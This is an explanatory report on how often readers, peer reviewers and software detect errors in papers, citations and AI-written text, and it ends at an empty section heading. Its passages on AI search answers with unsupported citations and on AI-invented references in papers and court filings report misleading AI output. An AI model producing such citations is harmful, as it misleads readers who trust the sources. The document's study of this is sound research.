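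These readers were looking for exactly this type of error, and the reports contained everything they needed to find it. Neither a missing source nor a lack of specialist knowledge can explain why they overlooked more than half of the discrepancies. Lack of time might explain part of it, since they spent a median of 23 minutes on a report. The search is also hard, because a reader who checks each number separately will not find a contradiction between two of them. She has to remember the 1.04 in the abstract when she reaches the 1.16 several pages later, and as the first section explained, readers forget exact numbers soonest.

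Other readers had presumably missed many of these discrepancies. Of the 50 reports never retracted, 24 contained at least one, although authors and journals had handled the reports before publication. Thirteen of the 100 trials had attracted a published letter or editorial raising concerns, but only two of these mentioned a discrepancy. This suggests, but does not establish, that the critics were reading for the overall argument, since they may have noticed other discrepancies and thought them too trivial to mention.

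The 2011 poster on data checking has five authors, but its own numbers conflict in two places. In the abstract, visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry, but in the results section the figure is 25 times more. The abstract also reports a significant advantage for reading aloud over visual checking, but the adjusted p-value in the poster's table is 0.224, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

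### Recomputing a reported statistic

Readers can find some conflicts only by doing a calculation. Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as three linked numbers: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (roughly, the sample size less a small adjustment) and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value. A program called statcheck extracts these numbers from a paper, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch.

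The correlation between time and accuracy in data checking shows how this works. Angosta and colleagues reported it as 0.14, with 152 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.075. To test a correlation r, one first converts it to a t statistic:

t = r × √(df / (1 − r²)) = 0.14 × √(152 / 0.9804) ≈ 1.74

This gives a p-value of about 0.083, but the reported 0.075 could still be correct because the researchers had rounded the correlation. The exact correlation could be anywhere from 0.135 to 0.145, which gives p-values from about 0.073 to 0.095. A checker who forgot about rounding would have wrongly flagged the reported p-value as an error.

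Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values, on papers from eight major psychology journals. Half of the papers that used null-hypothesis significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In one in eight, a mismatch may have changed whether a result counted as significant.

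Thomas Schmidt (2016) objected, in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to compensate, and statcheck may flag these corrections while passing papers that should have made them and did not. Nuijten's group replied in 2017 with a validation study that estimated the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on its settings. They conceded that corrections were more common than they had thought, but found that these did not account for the high rate of inconsistencies. The prevalence figure probably holds despite Schmidt's objection, though a flag on any single paper still needs to be checked by a person.

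The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, applies the same logic to averages. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.47. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too, but 3.47 × 25 is 86.75. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44, and 87 gives 3.48. No set of 25 answers has a mean of 3.47, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

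With 25 people, the possible means are 0.04 apart, so only 25 of the 100 pairs of decimal digits can occur. The test would therefore catch 75% of mistakes that produced random decimals. It would catch 40% with 60 people and none with 100 or more, because every two-decimal mean is then possible. With 25 people, it would also miss an error that turned 3.48 into 3.44, since both are possible means. The test can raise a false alarm if each person's score is itself an average. If each of the 25 people answered four questions, the mean comes from 100 whole-number answers, so 3.47 is possible.

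Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test.

These counts do not give a detection rate for authors or referees, since nobody knows how many such errors they removed before publication. Most authors and referees had probably never tried the calculation, because a mean of 3.47 on a seven-point scale looks ordinary.

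Spreadsheets make calculations harder to see because a cell displays the result of a formula instead of the formula itself. A reviewer may see a plausible total in a budget and have to open the cell to learn that the sum leaves out the last row. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Raymond Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors. Like the readers of the trial reports, the students missed many errors even though they knew to look for them. They found 63% of the errors when they worked alone and 83% in groups of three.

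### Numbers that only the source can refute

Internal checks cannot catch false numbers that are consistent with each other. The four scientists found no discrepancies in eight of the 50 retracted trials, and journals had retracted four of those eight for misconduct.

Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, computer scientists at the University of Aberdeen, studied errors that readers can find only by checking the source. They used basketball reports that AI systems had written from tables of game statistics. One of their examples, which they assembled from several systems' output, describes a team's "strong first half", in which it outscored its opponents 59–42. The score fits the description, but in the actual game the team was behind 46–52 at half-time.

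In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked three people to mark every error in 21 such reports, averaging 289 words each. The markers compared the text with the facts of the game and labelled each error as a wrong number, name or word, or as one of a few rarer types. The researchers paid them about $20 an hour and allowed 25 minutes per report. An error counted if at least two of the three marked it.

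The three markers found 418 errors, or about 20 per report. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were wrong words. For 42 of the 184 wrong numbers, one marker had not marked an error. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that the marker had usually just missed the error. By this measure, each marker caught about 92% of the wrong numbers on average.

That figure is far higher than the 46% for the trial reports, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies counted. The basketball study threw out errors that only one person had found, which raises the detection rate, while the study of trial reports kept them. Under the basketball study's rule, only the 147 discrepancies that two or three readers noticed would count, and the average detection rate for the trial reports would rise to 82%.

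The three markers were also unusually capable. Eighteen people had taken the qualifying test, which required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in one report. Ten made no real effort, and four of the other eight failed. All three who did the main task regularly watched or played basketball. Each report also contained about 20 errors, so they had good reason to suspect every figure. A reviewer of the forty-item brief, which has fewer than one error on average, would have much less reason.

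Some numbers take much more work to check than others. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, distinguish between numbers that a system copied wrongly from the data and numbers that it calculated wrongly, and both were common in another 60 reports. A marker can check that a player scored 20 points by looking at one cell in a table, but she has to add the scores of two quarters to check a half-time score. To check that a player is "averaging 19 points on the season so far", she would need the figures for every earlier game. The researchers told the markers to look at no more than four previous games and to label such claims as not checkable, so even this careful procedure left some numbers unverified because of the time they would take.

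Full marking cost about $30 per report, and the researchers wanted to know what cheaper methods would miss. The standard automatic measure at the time extracted facts from a report and compared them with the data table. The researchers tested it on the original 21 reports, then held a contest for better methods on 30 others. The best entry combined a person with software that highlighted suspicious passages. The table gives the share of marked errors that each method found.

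| Method | Wrong numbers | Wrong names | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard automatic measure | 34% | 39% | None |
| Best automatic entry in the contest | 78% | 75% | 51% |
| One person with automatic highlighting | 86% | 92% | 68% |

The standard measure also raised many false alarms, since 43% of the numbers it flagged as wrong were not among the marked errors. Developers had been citing scores above 90% on this measure as evidence that their systems were accurate, although those systems made 15 to 21 errors per report.

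The automatic entries did worst on claims that required combining several facts. All of them missed a sentence saying that a team got off to a quick start by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". A reader can see that this is wrong without a data table, because 28-28 is a tie. Of the 84 errors that every automatic entry missed, only 8% were plain numbers, compared with 33% of all the marked errors.

The proposal for the contest, *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020), had mentioned another cheap option, asking people to rate the accuracy of a whole report on a scale. Of the four teams that took part, three submitted automatic methods and the fourth submitted the highlighting software, both on its own and with a person. No team tried the overall rating.

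## Do readers notice citations that are false or do not support the claim?

A citation tells the reader where to find the source, which should make a wrong figure or a false claim easier to catch. But the citation itself can be wrong in three ways, and these take different amounts of work to discover.

| What is wrong | Example | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work does not exist | An article that no journal ever published | Search for the title |
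| The details are wrong | A real article with the wrong year, authors or page numbers | Find the publisher's record and compare |
| The work does not support the claim | A report cited for an infection rate of 3.1% that actually gives 1.3% | Open the source and read the relevant part |

A reader can usually search for a title or compare a reference with the publisher's record in a minute or two, without knowing the subject. But she has to open the source to check whether it supports the claim, because the title, authors and year can all be correct even when it doesn't. She may also need a subscription to get the source and some expertise to understand it.

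A citation can have a working link even if the cited article does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a reference to a 2022 journal article about AI and language learning. The article does not exist, but the link on its title opens a real paper about something else.

An invented reference can also be hard to tell from a careless one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue but entirely the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. Counts of invented references therefore depend on the rule used to identify them. Sakai and colleagues call a reference invented if they find no matching work, or if they find a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, match no reliable source.

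### Sources that do not support the claim

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have measured how often cited sources fail to support the claim. They call such a failure a quotation error, even when the author paraphrased the source. They usually pick references at random from published articles and compare each source with the sentence that cites it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these studies, which covered 32,074 quotations.

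| Type of error | Share of quotations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
| Minor | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |
| Secondary | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% |

A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one example from 1985, authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim roughly right. For example, an article referred to 42 patients when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A secondary error means citing a review instead of the original research, so the claim may be true. (The rows do not add up because different sets of studies reported each type.) Few of the errors are trivial. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and 74% moderately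 important.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had pooled 28 studies and found rates of 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones. A change in the denominator explains the fall to 16.9%, so the fall is not evidence that authors became more careful. Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and 25 of those citations are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per quotation, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement in quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, also calculated the rate per quotation and estimated 14.5% for original research articles.

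The studies behind these averages vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of their studies. The error rate in those was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24, so 16.9% may be too low. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a minor error. Jergas and Baethge cite one study in which agreement on minor errors was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate of major errors is therefore probably more reliable. If major errors occurred at that rate among the 12 citations in the forty-item brief, and were independent, 63% of such briefs would contain at least one citation that seriously misrepresents its source.

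Most of the articles in these studies had passed peer review and editing. A high detection rate is hard to believe given these error rates, although, like the counts of impossible means, they don't directly measure detection. If reviewers and editors had caught and corrected 70% of the errors, 56% of the quotations in submitted manuscripts would have had to be wrong for 16.9% to be wrong in print. If they had caught 20%, the rate in submitted manuscripts would be a more believable 21%. Some errors probably arose after review, when authors revised the text without updating the references.

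Lack of time could explain most of the false or unsupportive citations that reviewers miss. An article with 50 references contains about 78 quotations. If each took five minutes to check, an assumed but modest figure, a reviewer would need six and a half hours to check them all. A low detection rate therefore would not show that reviewers opened the sources and overlooked the mismatch.

### Citations in AI answers

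Readers can check claims much more easily when an AI search tool puts a link next to each one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which answers with such links people prefer. Users of a public website typed a question, received answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

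To analyse the votes, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores:

log-odds that answer A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × d

Here d is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. For two equally strong models, the coefficients translate into the following chances of winning:

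| Feature | β | Chance that A wins if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Number of citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Number of citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows come from about 800 conversations. An AI model compared each claim in them with the web page cited for it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The number of citations that contradicted their claim was not significantly associated with the votes.

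Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the presence of citations alone may sway people. If voters had routinely opened the links, supporting citations would probably have had a clear advantage. But the researchers stress that their results are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. The "irrelevant" label also covered citations that almost supported the claim, such as when the claim went slightly beyond its source, and a voter who opened the link might still have found it useful. Most importantly, a vote for an answer, like a high rating for a brief, does not show that the person missed its errors.

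For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to four AI search engines in early 2023 and hired 34 people to assess the answers. An assessor first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it was fluent and on whether it was helpful and informative. The same assessor then compared each sentence with the web pages cited for it.

| Search engine | Average usefulness | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support |
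|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The assessors rated the answers 4.50 for usefulness on average, then found that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence and that barely half of the sentences had full support. Across the four engines, those rated more useful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four averages and the usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points. Liu and colleagues also explain that Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. The assessors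 were probably marking down answers that missed the question.

YouChat's answers often had no citations for their claims, which a reader can see without opening any sources, yet the assessors rated them the most useful. Answers can therefore be rated highly useful even when their citations are missing or inaccurate. Because the assessors rated each answer only once, we can't tell whether they would have lowered their ratings after checking the citations. Checking was feasible, since the whole assessment took about four minutes per answer.

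AI models now invent far fewer references than they did in 2023. That year, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, although some still do. The test measured whether cited works exist, not how often real ones fail to support the claim.

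### Invented references in published papers

Even so, invented references have become more common in published papers. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff checked each one. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references that they confirmed as invented. They say these appeared in 51 papers in one place and 53 in another, about 1% either way. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published the references, so others can check them.

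A reader could have spotted some of these without looking anything up or knowing the field. One reference named its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", two gave "Firstname Lastname and Others", and three had preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". These may have reached publication because reviewers didn't read the reference list, or because they took the placeholders for unfinished formatting. Authors may also have added some references after review. But reviewers do receive papers with invented references. GPTZero had already found 50 in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026.

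One accepted NeurIPS paper had at least 13 invented references. If it had 80 references in all, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have had a 60% chance of picking an invented one, and the chance that at least one of three such reviewers did so would be about 94%. If the invented references were already there during review, probably none of the reviewers looked up even five references.

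Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers, with 741,656 references, from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology, including their workshops. Software compared the titles of the references with databases and flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers as suspicious. The researchers then checked these by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper, and found one in 295 papers. The other nine-tenths of the flagged papers were false alarms, often because the software had misread the text. The number of papers with an invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, had 154 such papers, or 3.7% of its total.

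These figures are minimums. The software checked only references that mentioned certain conferences or a large preprint archive. It also accepted any reference whose title closely matched a real one, so it would have missed the computing education reference, which had a real title but false authors.

Sakai and colleagues argue that only reviewers who know the cited literature well are likely to notice an invented reference, and that others could hardly find one in the time they have. This is convincing for reviewers who only read the reference list, but looking up a title takes no expertise. The bigger obstacle is that looking up references rarely turns up an invented one. The average EMNLP 2025 paper had about 43 references. If each affected paper contained one invented reference, a reviewer who looked up five references in every paper would find an invented one about once in 230 papers.

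Audits in other fields also show an increase. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In an automated audit of biomedical papers published in *The Lancet*, Columbia University researchers judged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000, to be probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

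*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a far larger number, 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, from an audit of 111 million references. The two audits are hard to compare because Yin's includes preprints, which authors post before peer review, and the researchers may have distinguished invented references from garbled ones differently. Yin also reports that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of the invented references. That fraction is the closest these audits come to a detection rate, although a reference can disappear between preprint and journal for reasons other than a reviewer's objection.

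The supposed author of a false citation occasionally notices it. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an automatic alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference as his own work, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

The audits show that invented references got past reviewers and editors, but they don't show whether anyone examined those references and accepted them. Published papers don't record what their reviewers looked up, so to find out, researchers would have to plant invented references in manuscripts and log each reviewer's searches.

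### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have also submitted documents with citations that AI made up. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware discovered invented legal authorities in a brief. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. If his account is right, he missed the errors partly because he lacked time.

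A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case after a lawyer submitted filings with false AI-generated citations. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and both were discovered only because someone checked. But lawyers and judges have a stronger reason to check citations than peer reviewers do. A lawyer can win an argument by showing that the other side's precedent does not exist, and a judge who relies on an invented case risks a wrong ruling. A peer reviewer can usually assess a paper's methods and results without looking up any of its references.

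## What do expert reviewers of scientific papers miss?

Peer reviewers need to judge whether a paper's methods and results are sound, even if they don't need to look up its references. In two experiments, researchers planted errors in papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to see how many of the errors they would report.

### Planted errors at the BMJ

For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two weaknesses each. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, reported in his editorial *Peer review* (1997) that the median was also two, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers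 to sign their reports made a significant difference.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, analysed a larger experiment. The researchers randomised 607 reviewers into two trained groups and one untrained group, and sent them three papers several months apart. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, gives the figures for the minor errors and reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

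| Experiment | Errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Larger trial, major errors, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Larger trial, major errors, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Larger trial, major errors, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Larger trial, minor errors, range over the three papers | 5 | 0.85–1.09 | 17–22% |

The rates for the second and third papers are probably a little high, because by then two of the three groups had received training and some of the weaker reviewers had dropped out. The team's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), reports that people who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 of its major errors on average, while those who continued found 2.67. Untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper,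 or 24%.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike, and if the procedure favours one group, the comparison loses much of its value. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. If about half of all reviewers mentioned it in the first paper, they must have found the other eight major errors only about 26% of the time. Schroter and colleagues specifically say that editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors concerning a study's context.

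### Large flaws and small ones

These results do not fit well with the idea that reviewers miss details because they judge the paper as a whole. A reviewer who asks only whether a paper is sound overall might well overlook a wrong digit in a table, but she should notice a study design that cannot support the conclusion. Yet the BMJ's reviewers missed about 70% of the errors that the researchers considered major. Since reviewers also miss major errors, a study finding that they caught few errors of detail would not by itself show that judging overall plausibility was the cause.

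Reviewers found the minor errors less often than the major ones, as the gist explanation predicts, but this supports the explanation only weakly. The researchers labelled errors by how much they matter, not by how much of the text they take up, and a major error such as a biased randomisation procedure may occupy one sentence of the methods section. Reviewers may also have noticed minor errors but not mentioned them because they thought the journal should reject the paper anyway.

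Discrepancies between parts of a paper are a better test, because each part can look sensible by itself. The scientists who read trial reports for Cole and colleagues caught at most 46% of such discrepancies on average, even though they were looking for nothing else. Reviewers who also have to assess the design, analysis and importance of the work presumably catch fewer. A possible example is in the 2004 paper on training, which gives a p-value of 0.001 in the abstract and 0.0002 in the results for the same difference between the same two groups. The abstract may give a value corrected for multiple comparisons, and the conclusion would be the same either way, so a reviewer who noticed might reasonably have said nothing.

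Some small errors matter far more than others. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (2008), a commentary on statistical reporting, compares two misprints in which 1.07 becomes 1.70. If the number is a chi-square statistic, the mistake does little harm. If it is a relative risk, which compares how often something happens in two groups, a 7% increase has become a 70% increase. Reviewers would probably notice such a mistake in the main result, but a typical epidemiology study reports dozens of estimates, and someone may later use any of them in a policy analysis.

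The commentary attributes the problem partly to lack of access and time. Reviewers seldom have the data or code, and could not realistically check them if they did. Statistical consistency checks, such as recomputing a p-value, can find some of these errors from the paper alone, but a wrong relative risk may be consistent with everything else in the paper, so even a careful reviewer may miss it.

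### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers of the paper with eight planted errors, and did not know it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She is sure that many other reviewers would have done the same and gone back to their day jobs.

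Her report would have counted as finding at most three of the eight errors, though she may have seen more and could probably have found others. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their own trial may likewise have stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper.

The effect on the measured detection rate can be large. Suppose a paper has nine errors and a reviewer works through it from beginning to end, stopping as soon as she has noted three. If she would notice each error independently with the probability in the left column, her report will contain the following on average:

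| Chance of noticing each error she reaches | Average number reported | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.52 | 28% |
| 50% | 2.89 | 32% |
| 70% | 3.00 | 33% |

A reviewer who would notice 70% of the errors looks almost the same as one who would notice half of them. All three measured rates are also close to those at the BMJ, so we cannot rule out from the averages alone that the reviewers were much better at noticing errors than the trials suggest.

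But other results from the trials show that stopping early is not the whole explanation. Houghton gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If no reviewer had reported more than three errors, an average of 2.58 would limit the standard deviation to about 1.04, so some reviewers must have reported well over three. In the 1998 trial, 16% of reviewers mentioned none of the planted errors, so they cannot have stopped because of those errors, although they may have stopped after finding some other fault.

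The reviewers who did not recommend rejection matter most here because they had found no fatal flaw that would have let them stop early. Those who wanted revisions also had good reason to list everything that the authors should fix. Yet the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Many reviewers therefore failed to report serious flaws even though they had not already decided to reject the paper. Stopping early may still be common, because finding more errors also makes a reviewer more likely to recommend rejection. Among untrained reviewers, 24% did not recommend rejecting the second paper, although the researchers considered all three papers bad enough to reject.

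Overall impressions may have affected some reviewers directly. A few discovered through literature searches that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of them assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted the text and looked harder for errors. The paper does not give the number of errors each group found. That comparison would have come close to testing whether a favourable first impression makes reviewers check less.

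### What training changed

Reviewers might also miss methodological flaws because they know too little about methods. The larger BMJ trial tested this. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received a package based on the same material to study at home. The control group received neither. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training.

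| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Recommended rejection, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find nearly one more of the nine major errors in the second paper, but they still missed about two-thirds of them. The improvement did not come from spending longer on the review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis that includes this trial, reports average reviewing times of 117 minutes with training and 109 without.

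Some of the improvement may have come from trained reviewers being more willing to criticise. The researchers counted how many planted errors reviewers reported, but did not count false alarms. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial could not show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected sound papers more often. Including an unaltered paper would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

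Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent when they tested reviewers again, with a third paper, six months after the training. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in this paper than in the second, but the control group improved by more. The advantage from home study fell from 1.00 to 0.66 errors and the advantage from the workshop from 0.83 to 0.47. Neither of the later advantages was statistically significant after adjusting for the first review and for multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers may have forgotten some of what they learned, or the control group may have improved with practice. The third paper may also have suited untrained reviewers better.

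Other studies also suggest that short training does little. The 2016 meta-analysis combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the results varied widely and many participants dropped out. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and judged that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

A day's training is a weak test of whether knowledge matters. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. They chose trials of medical records and communication, which are relevant to every field of medicine, so that reviewers would not need specialist clinical knowledge. Reviewers could still have missed many of the errors for lack of methodological knowledge, since the study did not test whether they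 could recognise the errors when shown them separately.

### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied the criticisms that reviewers make of real papers, with no planted errors. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and split the official reviews into separate criticisms. They also had three AI models from late 2025 review the original manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, the code and a web search. Then 45 scientists with expertise in the relevant subfields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

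| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistaken objections than the best human reviewers, but more of their criticisms passed all three tests. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the best humans on that measure.

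The comparison probably favours the AI models, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper. The average human review contained 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for AI, but a reviewer who can make only five points has reason to leave out the minor ones, and this raises the share that are significant. In total, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 times to criticisms from GPT-5.2. (Two scientists assessed some of the papers, so these totals count some criticisms twice.)

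Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different points. Only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched one in another's review, meaning that both made the same objection to the same part of the paper. This figure allows a rough check on the BMJ trials. If two reviewers find problems independently, and all problems are equally easy to find, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also makes estimates the other's detection rate. That estimate, about 26%, is within the 25–33% range that the BMJ trials found for serious planted errors.

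Some of that agreement must be luck, since the assumptions are unrealistic. Several reviewers notice the obvious problems, which raises the overlap. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, which lowers it. Many criticisms are also requests for more work or matters of opinion, which another competent reviewer might not share. Still, the low overlap shows that a single reviewer's report leaves out much of what a competent reader could object to.

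The AI models also raised points that no human reviewer had. These made up 26% of their criticisms, and the scientists judged 81.8% of them correct, although they were less often highly significant than the points that humans had also raised. But the models' criticisms overlapped much more than those of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human one. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two different human reviewers.

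Reviewers can miss things because they never examine them, and code is the clearest example. Source code came with 74% of the papers. In 28 written comments, the scientists credited an AI model with checking the manuscript against the code. In one physics paper, the main text described separate calculations for electrons with opposite spins, but the algorithm appeared to use two identical ones. GPT-5.2 compared the text with the code and pointed out that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist assessing the review was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes so much time.

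In another 15 comments, the scientists praised AI models for noticing mismatches between sections, such as the abstract and the results. A reviewer can find these by reading the paper carefully, without any extra files. The comments were voluntary, so they cannot be used to calculate detection rates, but they suggest that human reviewers skip some laborious checks they could make.

The AI models also made mistakes about details. In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model had described something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript gave the correction in an equation and several lines of explanation. According to Kim and colleagues, such mistakes occur because a model works from a summary when the files are too long to process at once, and the summary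 may omit the relevant passage.

More often, the models misjudged how much a problem mattered. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who assessed this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep them internal. Deciding which gaps matter takes the broad understanding that experienced reviewers use to judge a paper as a whole.

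### Errors left in published AI papers

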